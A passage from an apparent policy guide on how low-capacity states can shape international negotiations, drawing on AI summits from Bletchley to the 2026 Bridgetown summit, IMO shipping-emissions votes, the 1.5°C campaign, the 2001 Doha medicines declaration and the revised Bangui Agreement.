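Chairs and hosts can also shape an agenda without excluding anyone. Before the 2001 Doha conference, Stuart Harbinson of Hong Kong, who chaired the WTO's General Council, sent ministers a draft declaration without the square brackets that negotiators use to mark disputed wording. Many developing countries opposed negotiations on investment and competition policy, but the draft did not show this. Leaving out the brackets is defensible, since ministers cannot settle hundreds of them in a few days. Still, a delegate should worry if a repeated objection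 is missing from the chair's text or summary. A host can shape the agenda through the meeting's title, session themes and list of excluded subjects, so these are worth checking, especially if they appeared before any consultation.

A country's delegates to an international body sometimes work for someone other than its government. The best-known cases are at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. InfluenceMap, a research group, found in 2017 that 31% of states at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. Some governments also hire a private company to run their ship registry, which enters vessels under the national flag and collects the fees. International Registries, a company based in Virginia, does this for the Marshall Islands, and its staff have sat in the country's IMO delegation. The company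 benefits when more ships fly the flag, while rising seas threaten the islands. In 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to the IMO to ask for an emissions target for shipping, and the country became a leader of the states that pressed for the IMO's 2018 climate strategy.

A company employee on a delegation may be the only person who understands ship engines, so their presence alone doesn't prove capture. It is more suspicious if the employer earns money from the decision, or if nobody in the ministry saw the speech beforehand. Perhaps the clearest sign of capture is that a country takes one position on emissions at the IMO and the opposite one at the climate talks.

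AI has no comparably well-documented case, but the conditions for one exist. Many ministries have nobody who can interpret a model evaluation, a skill that is common at AI companies. A government that accepts a company's expert can limit the risk by having its own official do the speaking and have the final say on every statement.

### From safety at Bletchley to impact at New Delhi

The AI summits are a good test of how much a host can change the agenda. Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit and concentrated on frontier models. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the agenda also included energy use, job losses and disinformation, according to GZERO Media's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul*. Safety still produced the firmest results there. Sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed safety commitments,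 according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Governments also formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya was the only African country among the ten members GZERO Media listed before the network's November 2024 meeting.

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and gave more attention to AI in the public interest. India followed with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Three months earlier, the Embassy of India, Kathmandu (2025) had described AI as an "unprecedented opportunity" for developing countries to skip stages of development, and the New Delhi declaration reflects that view. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) list the declaration's main themes as sovereignty, wider access to AI resources, locally relevant innovation and resilience. They criticise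 it for omitting human rights and for having no way to track whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments.

New Delhi was the first summit in the series to take place in a developing country, yet Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, counted only two African heads of state there, those of Mauritius and Seychelles. Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. Only 11 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the declaration. More than 90 countries signed in all, according to Hickok and colleagues, so the African share was about 12%. At Bletchley it was about 11%, or three of 28 countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). The share hardly changed even though the agenda had moved a long way towards development.

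Nalwoga suggests that the organisers consulted African governments too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities. A third possible explanation is that some ministries had nobody free to get a declaration cleared in time. We cannot tell from the signatures alone which of these explanations is right. African governments took part in the preparations, and Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital, so some of them at least saw the agenda early.

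Successive summit hosts may have diluted the focus on safety. The summits began with whether anyone could control frontier models, and Hickok and colleagues describe them as often resembling trade shows by the end. Safety specialists were still in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a session there on the gap between fast deployment and inadequate safety measures, but an outside group, AI Safety Connect, convened it.

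The other reading is that New Delhi corrected an agenda that a few rich countries had drawn too narrowly. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the summit that AI's future could not be left to a few wealthy countries or billionaires (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026)). Governments also ranked capacity-building first in their submissions to the Global Dialogue, which supports this reading.

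The correction reading is stronger on topics, because a government that cannot test or switch off an AI system has a safety problem even if no frontier laboratory is on its territory. The dilution reading has a better case on commitments. Named companies promised specific safety measures in Seoul, and it is harder to identify anything as definite from New Delhi. However, the Seoul commitments were also voluntary, and the summit series has never had a body to check whether promises are kept. That weakness has existed from the start, so it is hard to blame on developing countries' priorities.

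Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no secretariat, no agreed way of choosing hosts and no agenda covering several years. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues had seen no confirmation by March 2026. A small state therefore has the most influence in the few months when a new host is still choosing themes. The next host can drop an item that the previous one accepted, so somebody has to propose it again every year.

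### What governments asked for in September 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, most governments already accepted that AI belonged on the agenda. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that had raised it, whereas only five had done so four years earlier. The UN's technology envoy counted 135 leaders, up from three in 2017. Governments disagreed about what to do next, and the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected show that developing countries did not have a common position.

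Nigeria objected to putting risk first. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, acknowledged that AI could be used in war, but refused to give up the country's technological future to "paranoia" and stressed health, education and farming. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, provided that slowing down did not let a few countries or companies control access. Negotiators can use this position, because it would allow Pakistan to support a limit on frontier training in return for guaranteed access.

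The Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) wanted money and a role in writing the rules. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka supported the Global Dialogue and the planned fund for AI capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals. At the Security Council, according to Dunya News, Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not properly helped to write. The DRC mines more cobalt than any other country, so it has something to bargain with that most low-capacity states lack. It is unclear how much this would help in an AI negotiation, since most cobalt goes into batteries.

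Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that every state should have had the chance to shape the rules on AI because AI would affect them all. That same month, the Bahamas' innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, similarly wanted small islands included from the outset, and he warned that access to the technology would mean little without the capacity to use it (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)).

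A demand for participation is the easiest of these for other governments to support, because it doesn't commit them to any position on frontier models. It also leaves open what the new participants would argue for, so Nigeria and Pakistan could both vote for Mottley's principle and then oppose each other on slowing development.

### The Bridgetown summit of 23 November 2026

Two months after that speech, Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Jahangir and Hendrix note that Barbados had already agreed to host the second in-person meeting of the UN scientific panel in November. That probably made a summit much cheaper to add, since panel members would be travelling to the island anyway. Mottley also had an audience beyond the Caribbean, because Barbados chairs the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries (Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres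 Press Conference* (2026)). Guterres had little time left in office, as his term ends in December 2026.

Nation News' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) appeared on 31 October, 23 days before the event. The summit fell one day after COP31, the UN climate conference in Türkiye, ended in collapse. The short notice and the timing would have made it harder for a small ministry to send someone who had read the papers, though participants could join online.

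Organisers of the Bridgetown AI summit expected about 150 people, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, company leaders and heads of AI safety institutes, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to 谭's report for Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages. The attendance total gives little indication of how many low-capacity states had an official there who could speak for the government.

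The hosts left military uses of AI off the programme and planned no negotiated outcome. Both choices made it easier for the United States and China to take part but limited what the summit could achieve. One roundtable dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

The hosts presented capacity as part of safety. The day before, the scientific panel had published a brief on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The UN's envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. This scientific framing works well because it gives governments concerned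 mainly with development a reason to discuss testing and those concerned mainly with frontier risk a reason to fund it.

Mottley went further than the organisers' programme. When asked, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted the power to stop using a product to be a condition of its sale. Macron similarly argued that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles to gain access to markets. A small buyer cannot impose such terms alone, but low-capacity states are customers, and the idea builds on that role.

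#### The Call to Action and the request for a framework

The summit's published outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They wanted stronger institutions for handling AI risks and, according to Mottley, urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, connected the summit with an earlier Finnish-Norwegian call on the same subject (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

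In a separate and more ambitious request, Guterres asked member states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026)). The framework would have six parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the rest. Gill had explained beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres accepted that national approaches would differ, but wanted comparable evaluations, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

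The strength of the request varied between statements. News reports such as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) led with the deadline. On the same day, according to allAfrica, Guterres also described the call from Bridgetown as asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework. At the Security Council a day later, he spoke of "working toward" one (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Governments can begin discussions without finishing them, so a small state that wants the framework should quote the version with the deadline.

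The proposal's six parts include two things Barbados wanted, support for every country and testing. They leave out the buyer's right to cut off a model and the developer's liability for damage. As with cotton, the demands that would burden the most powerful participants are the most likely to drop out. Barbados will have to raise these two again wherever drafting begins.

As of early December 2026, the summit has not changed any country's legal duties or any company's release decisions. Member states have not agreed to write the framework, and the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of $3 billion, is still a proposal. The United States and China are still competing to lead in AI. In September, President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax", and later that month he hosted American executives who signed a voluntary safety code.

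Guterres has promised to press the issue on his successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen when he spoke in Bridgetown. The second Global Dialogue and the Geneva summit both fall before his one-year period ends on 23 November 2027, so Barbados and its allies have about five months to get the framework onto the programme in New York and about six and a half for Geneva.

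## Building a coalition that holds

Barbados will need allies to keep its demands in the texts drafted in New York and Geneva. A coalition is a group of states that coordinates positions and shares negotiating work. It helps low-capacity states cover many meetings with few delegates, and it lets them share expertise. Ten governments can all rely on the one lawyer among them who understands a clause. Together they also have ten votes in forums that vote, and can credibly refuse to agree in forums that work by consensus.

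Believable refusals matter most in bodies that rarely vote. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, only Bolivia objected to the main decisions. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared them adopted anyway, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. A year earlier, in Copenhagen, a handful of objectors had stopped the conference from adopting its main text. No rule sets how many objections a chair must respect, but these cases suggest that a small group can block a decision when a single country cannot.

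Coalition members give something up by joining. The group either asks only for what its least enthusiastic member will sign, or adds every member's favourite item until the list is too long to negotiate. The few members with staff to spare do most of the drafting, so their priorities tend to become the group's without anyone intending it. If one of those governments makes its own deal with a large power, the others may lose their only drafter as well as a vote.

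### The islands and 1.5°C

At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, the Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, asked governments to keep global warming below 1.5°C. Most large emitters had settled on 2°C. The extra half degree could make countries of low coral atolls uninhabitable. By then, more than 100 governments, mostly of poor countries, supported the lower limit.

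The small island states failed to get their 1.5°C limit adopted at the Copenhagen climate talks. In the first week, Tuvalu asked for formal talks on a new binding protocol, which would also have placed duties on the larger developing countries. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it, although they and many of the islands belonged to the same bloc, the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main negotiating group for developing countries. Fewer than 30 governments then drafted the Copenhagen Accord, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of it among themselves. The accord endorsed a 2°C limit and mentioned 1.5°C only in its last paragraph, as something for a review to consider by 2015.

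The alliance also split in public. President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives had been in the small drafting group and urged others to accept the accord, which came with a promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. Tuvalu's negotiator rejected the accord and compared the money to thirty pieces of silver.

The review clause turned out to be the useful part. Governments confirmed it in Cancún, and from 2013 to 2015 negotiators questioned more than 70 experts in formal sessions. The resulting report concluded that 2°C of warming was not safe and that governments should treat it as a line to defend, though less warming would be better. From then on, the islands could cite one of the climate convention's own documents, which was much harder to dismiss than a speech.

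In 2015 Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, spent months meeting ministers from rich and poor countries in private. The group went public in the second week of the Paris conference as the High Ambition Coalition. It included the EU and dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The United States joined within days, and Brazil followed near the end of the conference. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

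The islands owed much of their success to larger allies and outside events. The United States and China had announced their emissions targets together a year earlier, and solar power had become far cheaper. France, as host, badly wanted to avoid a repeat of the failed Copenhagen talks. The United States and the European Union had their own reason to back the islands, since doing so put pressure on China and India to accept common reporting rules. Large emitters could also accept the 1.5°C goal easily because each country sets its own target and the agreement doesn't require any particular cut. The islands made a concession in return. They got a separate article on loss and damage, but at American insistence the accompanying decision says that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation.

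The islands probably would not have won without these allies, but it is hard to name anyone else who would have kept 1.5°C in the texts from 2009 to 2015. The Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on 1.5°C. The panel reported in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to meet that limit, and this finding became the basis for many national targets.

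### Patents and public health in 2001

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines. In 2000, patented drugs for one AIDS patient cost more than $10,000 a year. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered generic copies for $350. African governments with millions of infected citizens wanted assurance that they could buy or license such copies without facing a WTO case. They had reason to worry, because 39 drug companies were suing South Africa over its medicines law and the United States had opened a dispute against Brazil.

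Odell and Sell (2006), in *Reframing the Issue*, explain how a coalition of weak states got a declaration on drug patents from the WTO's Doha conference in November 2001. The first part of their account concerns how people outside the negotiations saw the subject. For years the industry had presented patents as a matter of property and piracy, so a government that copied a drug looked like a thief. The coalition and its supporters, including Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam, presented the same rules as a matter of life and death. Newspapers in rich countries adopted this view, which made the industry's view embarrassing to defend. The companies dropped their case that April, and the United States dropped its dispute in June.

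The second part of building a coalition is keeping it together. The African Group asked for a special session on medicines, held in June, and in September about 60 developing countries, including Brazil and India, tabled a draft declaration. Its key sentence was that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" members from protecting public health. The United States responded with two offers that would help some of these countries but not Brazil or India. The least developed countries could wait until 2016 to protect drug patents, and sub-Saharan African countries would face no WTO cases over measures against AIDS.

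The African governments stayed in the coalition rather than take the offers, and Odell and Sell treat this as essential to the result. Economics partly explains why they stayed. The members had different interests, but each needed the others to win. Most African countries had no factories that could make the drugs, so the legal freedom to copy a medicine was worth little to them if the Indian or Brazilian firm that would supply it could no longer legally copy it.

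Ministers agreed in Doha that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from taking measures to protect public health. This wording is softer than "shall", and lawyers still argue about its force. The declaration also confirmed that each member may decide the grounds on which it licenses a generic copy without the patent holder's consent. The least developed countries held out and still got the extension to 2016 that they had been offered on the side.

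Here too the coalition had luck and large allies. In October 2001, after anthrax letters killed people in the United States, the American health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro to get a lower price, and Canada ordered generic copies. The attacks may well explain why Washington gave way, but they cannot explain why the coalition formed, because it had tabled its draft two weeks before the first anthrax case came to light. The United States also wanted a new trade round after the failure in Seattle, and it needed the African Group's consent to get one. Brazil and India supplied much of the legal skill.

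The declaration left out the hardest problem, which was how a country with no drug industry could import generics made under such a licence. Members agreed on a procedure in 2003, but it was so cumbersome that only one country, Rwanda, received medicines through it in the following two decades.

### The shipping vote of October 2025

The IMO's talks on emissions from ships show a coalition under much heavier pressure. Pacific islands had long asked for a flat levy. By February 2025, 51 countries were co-sponsoring their proposal, which combined the levy with a fuel standard, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. In April, governments approved a weaker compromise, the Net-Zero Framework. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, ships that missed a target for cleaner fuel would pay $100 for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, rising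 to $380 for those that also missed a more lenient limit. The money would go to a fund for developing countries and low-emission ships.

The vote in April was 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions. Among the islands, Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu abstained, while the Cook Islands and Samoa voted in favour (RNZ, 2025). Those that abstained thought the framework was too weak, and they were probably right, but they also showed everyone that the levy's strongest supporters would not defend the deal that replaced it.

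Before the measure's formal adoption, due in October, a US State Department spokesperson told E&E News (*Trump threatens to use tariffs to derail global climate measure*) that the government was preparing "tariffs, visa restrictions, or port levies" in case it passed. Delegates from a Pacific island told Dialogue Earth that senior American officials had pressed several Pacific capitals to withdraw their support. A Finnish delegate, Anita Mäkinen, said the lobbying focused on small island states and countries with large ship registries. Albon Ishoda, a Marshall Islands ambassador, wrote afterwards in a post republished by PINA, a Pacific news service, that the Pacific had been "ignored, bullied, threatened, cornered, sidelined and harassed".

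The framework's supporters never got a vote on it. Brazil asked for one on the last day, and Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. Under the IMO's rules, a procedural motion comes before a substantive one, according to Seas At Risk, an environmental group. The adjournment passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* notes that the motion needed 54 of the 106 votes cast. If four of the 57 had voted against it, the motion would have tied and failed. Pacific delegates walked out in protest.

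Most European and Pacific countries opposed the delay. Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which all earn money from registering foreign ships, voted for it. The Bahamas and Saint Kitts and Nevis belong to the island alliance. Kenya, China and India had backed the framework in April but also voted for the delay.

#### How much the threats explain

Researchers at University College London, in a statement carried in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, treat the changed votes as evidence that the American threats worked. That is plausible, particularly for countries whose ships call at American ports, but the changed votes cannot prove it. The two votes were on different questions, and Seas At Risk points out that some governments that supported or accepted the adjournment did not oppose the framework. More delegations also took part in October (127)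 than in April (103), according to CIMAC, an engine industry association.

Some small states had worries unrelated to US threats. Benoit Bardouille, representing Dominica, told Dialogue Earth that Caribbean countries import much of what they consume and that higher shipping costs would raise prices. Papua New Guinea's delegate wanted to know how the fund would distribute its money, which nobody had yet decided. Tristan Smith, one of the UCL researchers, called such worries "very legitimate"; his group estimated that the cost of transporting traded goods could rise by about 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035. Threats work best on governments that already have doubts, and the framework's supporters had not addressed these. Even the Cook Islands, which came ready to adopt the framework, said afterwards through its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Immigration that the pause "may ultimately be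 beneficial".

#### What the 2026 talks decided

In spring 2026 American officials drafted a cable calling on other IMO members to end consideration of the framework, E&E News reported. The coalition still partly recovered. At the IMO's session in April and May, 55 countries spoke in favour of the framework, according to Sea and Job, a maritime site. They included Kenya, which had voted for the delay, and the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, which had abstained a year earlier. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the talks were "back on track", according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026).

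Members had set aside 4 December for the adoption vote. A working group in late November ended without an agreed text, although most states that spoke still supported the two-tier target and the central fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). The regular committee then took over the day reserved for the vote. Dominguez defended the change, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to apply later, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

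Members approved an outline for a new text instead. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two tiers with a single target path that would split in two at an unspecified date. Companies could also meet their obligations by investing in shipping projects and earning a return, rather than paying into the fund. A delegate warned that the money would go to commercially attractive projects and reach small islands last. Negotiators will take up the new text in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

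In a note attached to the draft, Tonga expressed "fundamental concern" and predicted that the main disputes would return at the next session. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said the islands might turn to other bodies, such as the International Court of Justice. The islands have now moved from a levy to the framework, and then to an outline weaker than either. Most members supported the framework's core design at every stage, but the organisation prefers not to vote, so a majority has less influence there than its size suggests.

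### Four conditions for cohesion

Four differences between these cases seem to matter, and a government can check for each of them before it joins a coalition.

- **A shared and specific demand.** Ask three members separately to write down what the group wants. If the sentences differ in substance, the other side will find the difference.
- **Shared losses.** Each member should lose something it cares about if the group fails. Members need not lose the same thing, as the African Group, Brazil and India showed.
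- **An agreed fallback.** Members should know beforehand what is the least they will accept, and whether they will object, abstain or vote yes when they are offered it.
- **Protection against side deals.** Members should report private offers and threats to each other, and the group should have some way to make leaving costly or staying cheaper.

| Condition | Islands and 1.5°C | Medicines, 2001 | Shipping, 2025 |
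|---|---|---|---|
| Specific demand | Yes, a single number | Yes, one sentence | Yes for the levy; much less so for the framework |
| Shared losses | Yes | Yes, though of different kinds | No: import costs and registry income pulled some states away |
| Agreed fallback | No in 2009; a workable one by 2015 | Partly; members accepted softer wording together | No; the islands split in April |
| Protection against side deals | Weak in 2009, better in Paris with large allies | Fairly strong; the offers were public and campaigners were watching | Weak against threats made to one capital at a time |

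The four conditions fit these cases partly because they were drawn from them. The campaign to cut cotton subsidies is a fairer test. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali had a precise demand and the same losses, and they have stayed together for more than 20 years without getting the cuts they wanted. So the conditions may predict whether a coalition lasts, but lasting is not enough to win when the other side loses nothing by waiting. A group that met all four conditions and still broke up at the first private offer would count against them, as would a group that met none and stayed together.

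The voting rule also changes how much cohesion a group needs. The medicines coalition only needed enough members willing to withhold consensus, and it would have survived losing ten. The framework's supporters needed half the votes cast just to keep the meeting open and two-thirds to adopt the amendment, so each defection hurt their chances. Low-capacity states are in a stronger position when they can block something others want than when they need others to act.

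### The G77, the African Group and AI

The G77, with more than 130 members, is the largest existing coalition in AI. Its members can agree on capacity-building. China introduced a resolution on it that more than 140 countries sponsored, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in July 2024. But the bloc includes China, which builds frontier models, Gulf states that are spending heavily on data centres, and countries with no AI industry at all. Its members would have very different things to lose from restrictions on frontier training.

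The African Group is smaller, with 54 votes. It has the medicines campaign as a precedent, and the African Union has had a continental AI strategy since 2024. But in September 2026 the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models, and that same month Nigeria's vice president objected to putting risk first. African states would have to settle this disagreement before they could form a common position on frontier safety.

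Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that the Global South is too varied to become a third pole beside the established powers in the near future. They sort its members into four types, according to what a government can do and what it wants:

- most African Union members, which put development first
- Southeast Asian states, which balance outside rules against their own priorities
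- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which seek autonomy and want to shape rules themselves
- Pacific and Caribbean islands, which work mostly through outside institutions

Cai and Guan expect loose coordination on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI in public services. Coordination on computing power, for example, might appeal to many governments because all of Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the number in the United States.

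The argument is convincing about the Global South as a whole but applies much less to smaller groups. The bloc in the climate talks was just as varied, including both Saudi Arabia and the Maldives, and the island states succeeded by organising separately and finding allies outside it. A bigger gap in the forecast is that none of the four issues deals directly with dangerous capabilities in frontier models, so governments could coordinate on all four and still leave the safety rules to others.

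### Who signed in Shanghai and who signed the Call for Control

Two groups formed in 2026 look at first like candidates for an AI coalition. The first is WAICO, which China proposed and 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July. Its founding agreement is meant to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and to promote cooperation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

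Its low-income members are hard to count because Xinhua and AsiaOne together name only 11 of the 29 founders. Xinhua names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and mentions 10 African and 12 Asian countries without listing them. The World Bank classes none of the 11 as low-income, though Laos was on the UN's list of least developed countries when it signed. The count therefore depends mainly on the ten African signatories. Roughly 20 of Africa's 54 countries are low-income, so about four of the ten would be if they were typical, but there is no particular reason to think they are.

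The second group signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September. Norway and Finland seem to have started it, since their leaders come first on a list that is otherwise nearly alphabetical. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach agreed capability thresholds.

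The version on the Finnish president's website has 22 signatures. One is from the president of the European Commission and two are from Finland, so it covers 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21, perhaps by including Finland twice. None of the 20 is a low-income or least developed country. The poorest is Kenya, a lower-middle-income country. Singapore, one of the richest states in the world, is the only signatory in the island alliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc notes.

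Neither group resembles the island alliance. WAICO has a powerful host, and its members have not announced any demands. It could still be useful to them, because China's developers make many of the open models that poorer countries use. A few members could use their membership to ask for safety tests of those models in their own languages before release.

The Call for Control has a much more specific demand, but its signatories have few shared stakes. Germany and Canada could write their own testing rules, while Kenya would find that much harder. For low-capacity states, the call is more promising as an ally than as a coalition. It remains open for endorsement, it already says that countries in all regions should have access to "trusted evaluation", and a list of signatories with no low-income country is an awkward basis for a global institution. Fifteen poor states would have bargaining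 power if they offered to sign together on condition that the sponsors paid for a regional testing centre, but they would lose it once they had signed separately.

The group around the Bridgetown summit is perhaps the closest in spirit, because it has a small-state leader and a moral argument. It still lacks an equivalent of the 1.5°C target, a demand short enough for every member to repeat and precise enough for others to refuse.

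### What an AI coalition could bargain with

Votes are probably low-capacity states' best asset, though a limited one. African states alone have 28% of the votes in the General Assembly. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. This suggests that states with frontier AI developers would also stay out of a ban on frontier training if only other states supported it. Votes can achieve more when the majority doesn't need the minority's signature. Vanuatu led a campaign for the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice about states' duties on climate change, and in 2025 the court advised that states have legal duties to act. A similar group could seek an opinion on what a government owes other countries when a company on its territory releases a dangerous model. The opinion would not be binding, but ministries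 and courts could cite it for years.

Languages give a smaller kind of leverage that is easier to use. A developer needs people who speak Wolof or Haitian Creole to tell whether a model gives dangerous answers in those languages. It can hire them abroad, so a government cannot really withhold the language. But several governments together can offer an agreed set of tests, local experts to run them and a result that all of their regulators would accept, which would save a developer from dealing with each country separately.

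Minerals give a country less leverage over AI rules than they appear to. The Democratic Republic of Congo sharply raised the price of cobalt by suspending exports in 2025 and then setting quotas. But much of the refining happens in China, and mineral deals are usually bilateral. A government that can get a power station for its cobalt has little reason to use that influence to seek an AI testing clause for its neighbours.

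**Data** gives most countries even less leverage. Developers have already collected much of what is public, and a small state's records add little to a general-purpose model. Health records and recordings of rarely written languages are exceptions, but a company can approach ministries one by one and sign with whichever asks for the least.

An AI coalition is most likely to break up through side deals. Shipping states feared losing access to American ports. Governments that rely on American or Chinese models could fear losing access to those models, and Pax Silica members' anxious questions after Fable 5 was delayed suggest that some already do. An offer of free licences or a data centre could draw a government away from the coalition just as a threat could.

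A group of perhaps ten states that share a few languages could form a coalition at little cost. It might demand that no developer sell a frontier model to members' governments without publishing safety results in those languages, and accept results within six months of the sale as a fallback. Members would agree to show each other any related offer from a company or a large power before answering it. They would also agree to buy from at least two suppliers in different countries where they can, so that losing access to one would hurt less.

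## Taking technical assistance without losing control of the position

Ten states could agree to demand safety results in their own languages and still have nobody who can check the results. Most would look for outside help. Technical assistance means training, advice, staff, travel money or equipment that a donor gives a government to help it negotiate or apply rules. The donor usually has a view on what the rules should say.

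Travel money lets a delegate attend meetings, but the delegate may be slow to oppose the organisation that paid for the trip. The benefits of training last longer, but training also teaches officials which questions are normal to ask, and a course on complying with a treaty may not explain how to delay it. Expert advice works faster, though a ministry with no expert of its own can't easily tell a careful opinion from a slanted one. A ready-made draft saves the most work but is the riskiest, because any clause that nobody in the ministry questions stays as the drafter wrote it.

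### The revised Bangui Agreement

A group of mostly French-speaking African states shares a single law on patents, trademarks and copyright, the Bangui Agreement, which applies directly in each state that ratifies it. A regional office in Yaoundé, the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, from its French initials), runs the system. In February 1999 the members signed a revised version of the agreement to comply with the WTO's TRIPS agreement. The revision came into force in 2002, when OAPI had 16 members, 12 of them least developed countries.

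The revision went well beyond TRIPS (Deere 2009, *La mise en application de l'Accord sur les ADPIC en Afrique francophone*). It narrowed the grounds on which a government could license a generic medicine without the patent holder's consent. It extended most copyright to 70 years after the author's death, although TRIPS required only 50. It also barred importers from buying a patented product more cheaply abroad unless they bought it from another member. In 2002 a tablet of Combivir, an AIDS drug, cost $1.96 in Togo, $0.94 in Senegal and $0.65 in India. Togo could import it from Senegal but not from India, even though the Senegalese price was about 45% higher.

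The poorest members also took on these duties early. Deere calculates that they did so about 11 years before the WTO required it, and 14 years before for medicines. Part of that gap exists because the WTO later extended their deadline, which in 1999 was still 2006. But five of the 12 ratified the agreement after Doha, where African governments had helped win the extension to 2016 for medicines.

#### Who wrote the text

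OAPI's head office advertised for someone to draft the revision, then hired its own former director general, Denis Ekani, before the deadline for bids. Ekani worked on the text in 1996 and 1997. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, a UN agency), the French patent office and UPOV, a union of states that protects plant breeders' rights, contributed. The head office sent drafts to the member governments, and experts met four times, but the member states never formally negotiated the text with each other. Deere found no written comments from any of them and no serious study of what the new rules would cost.

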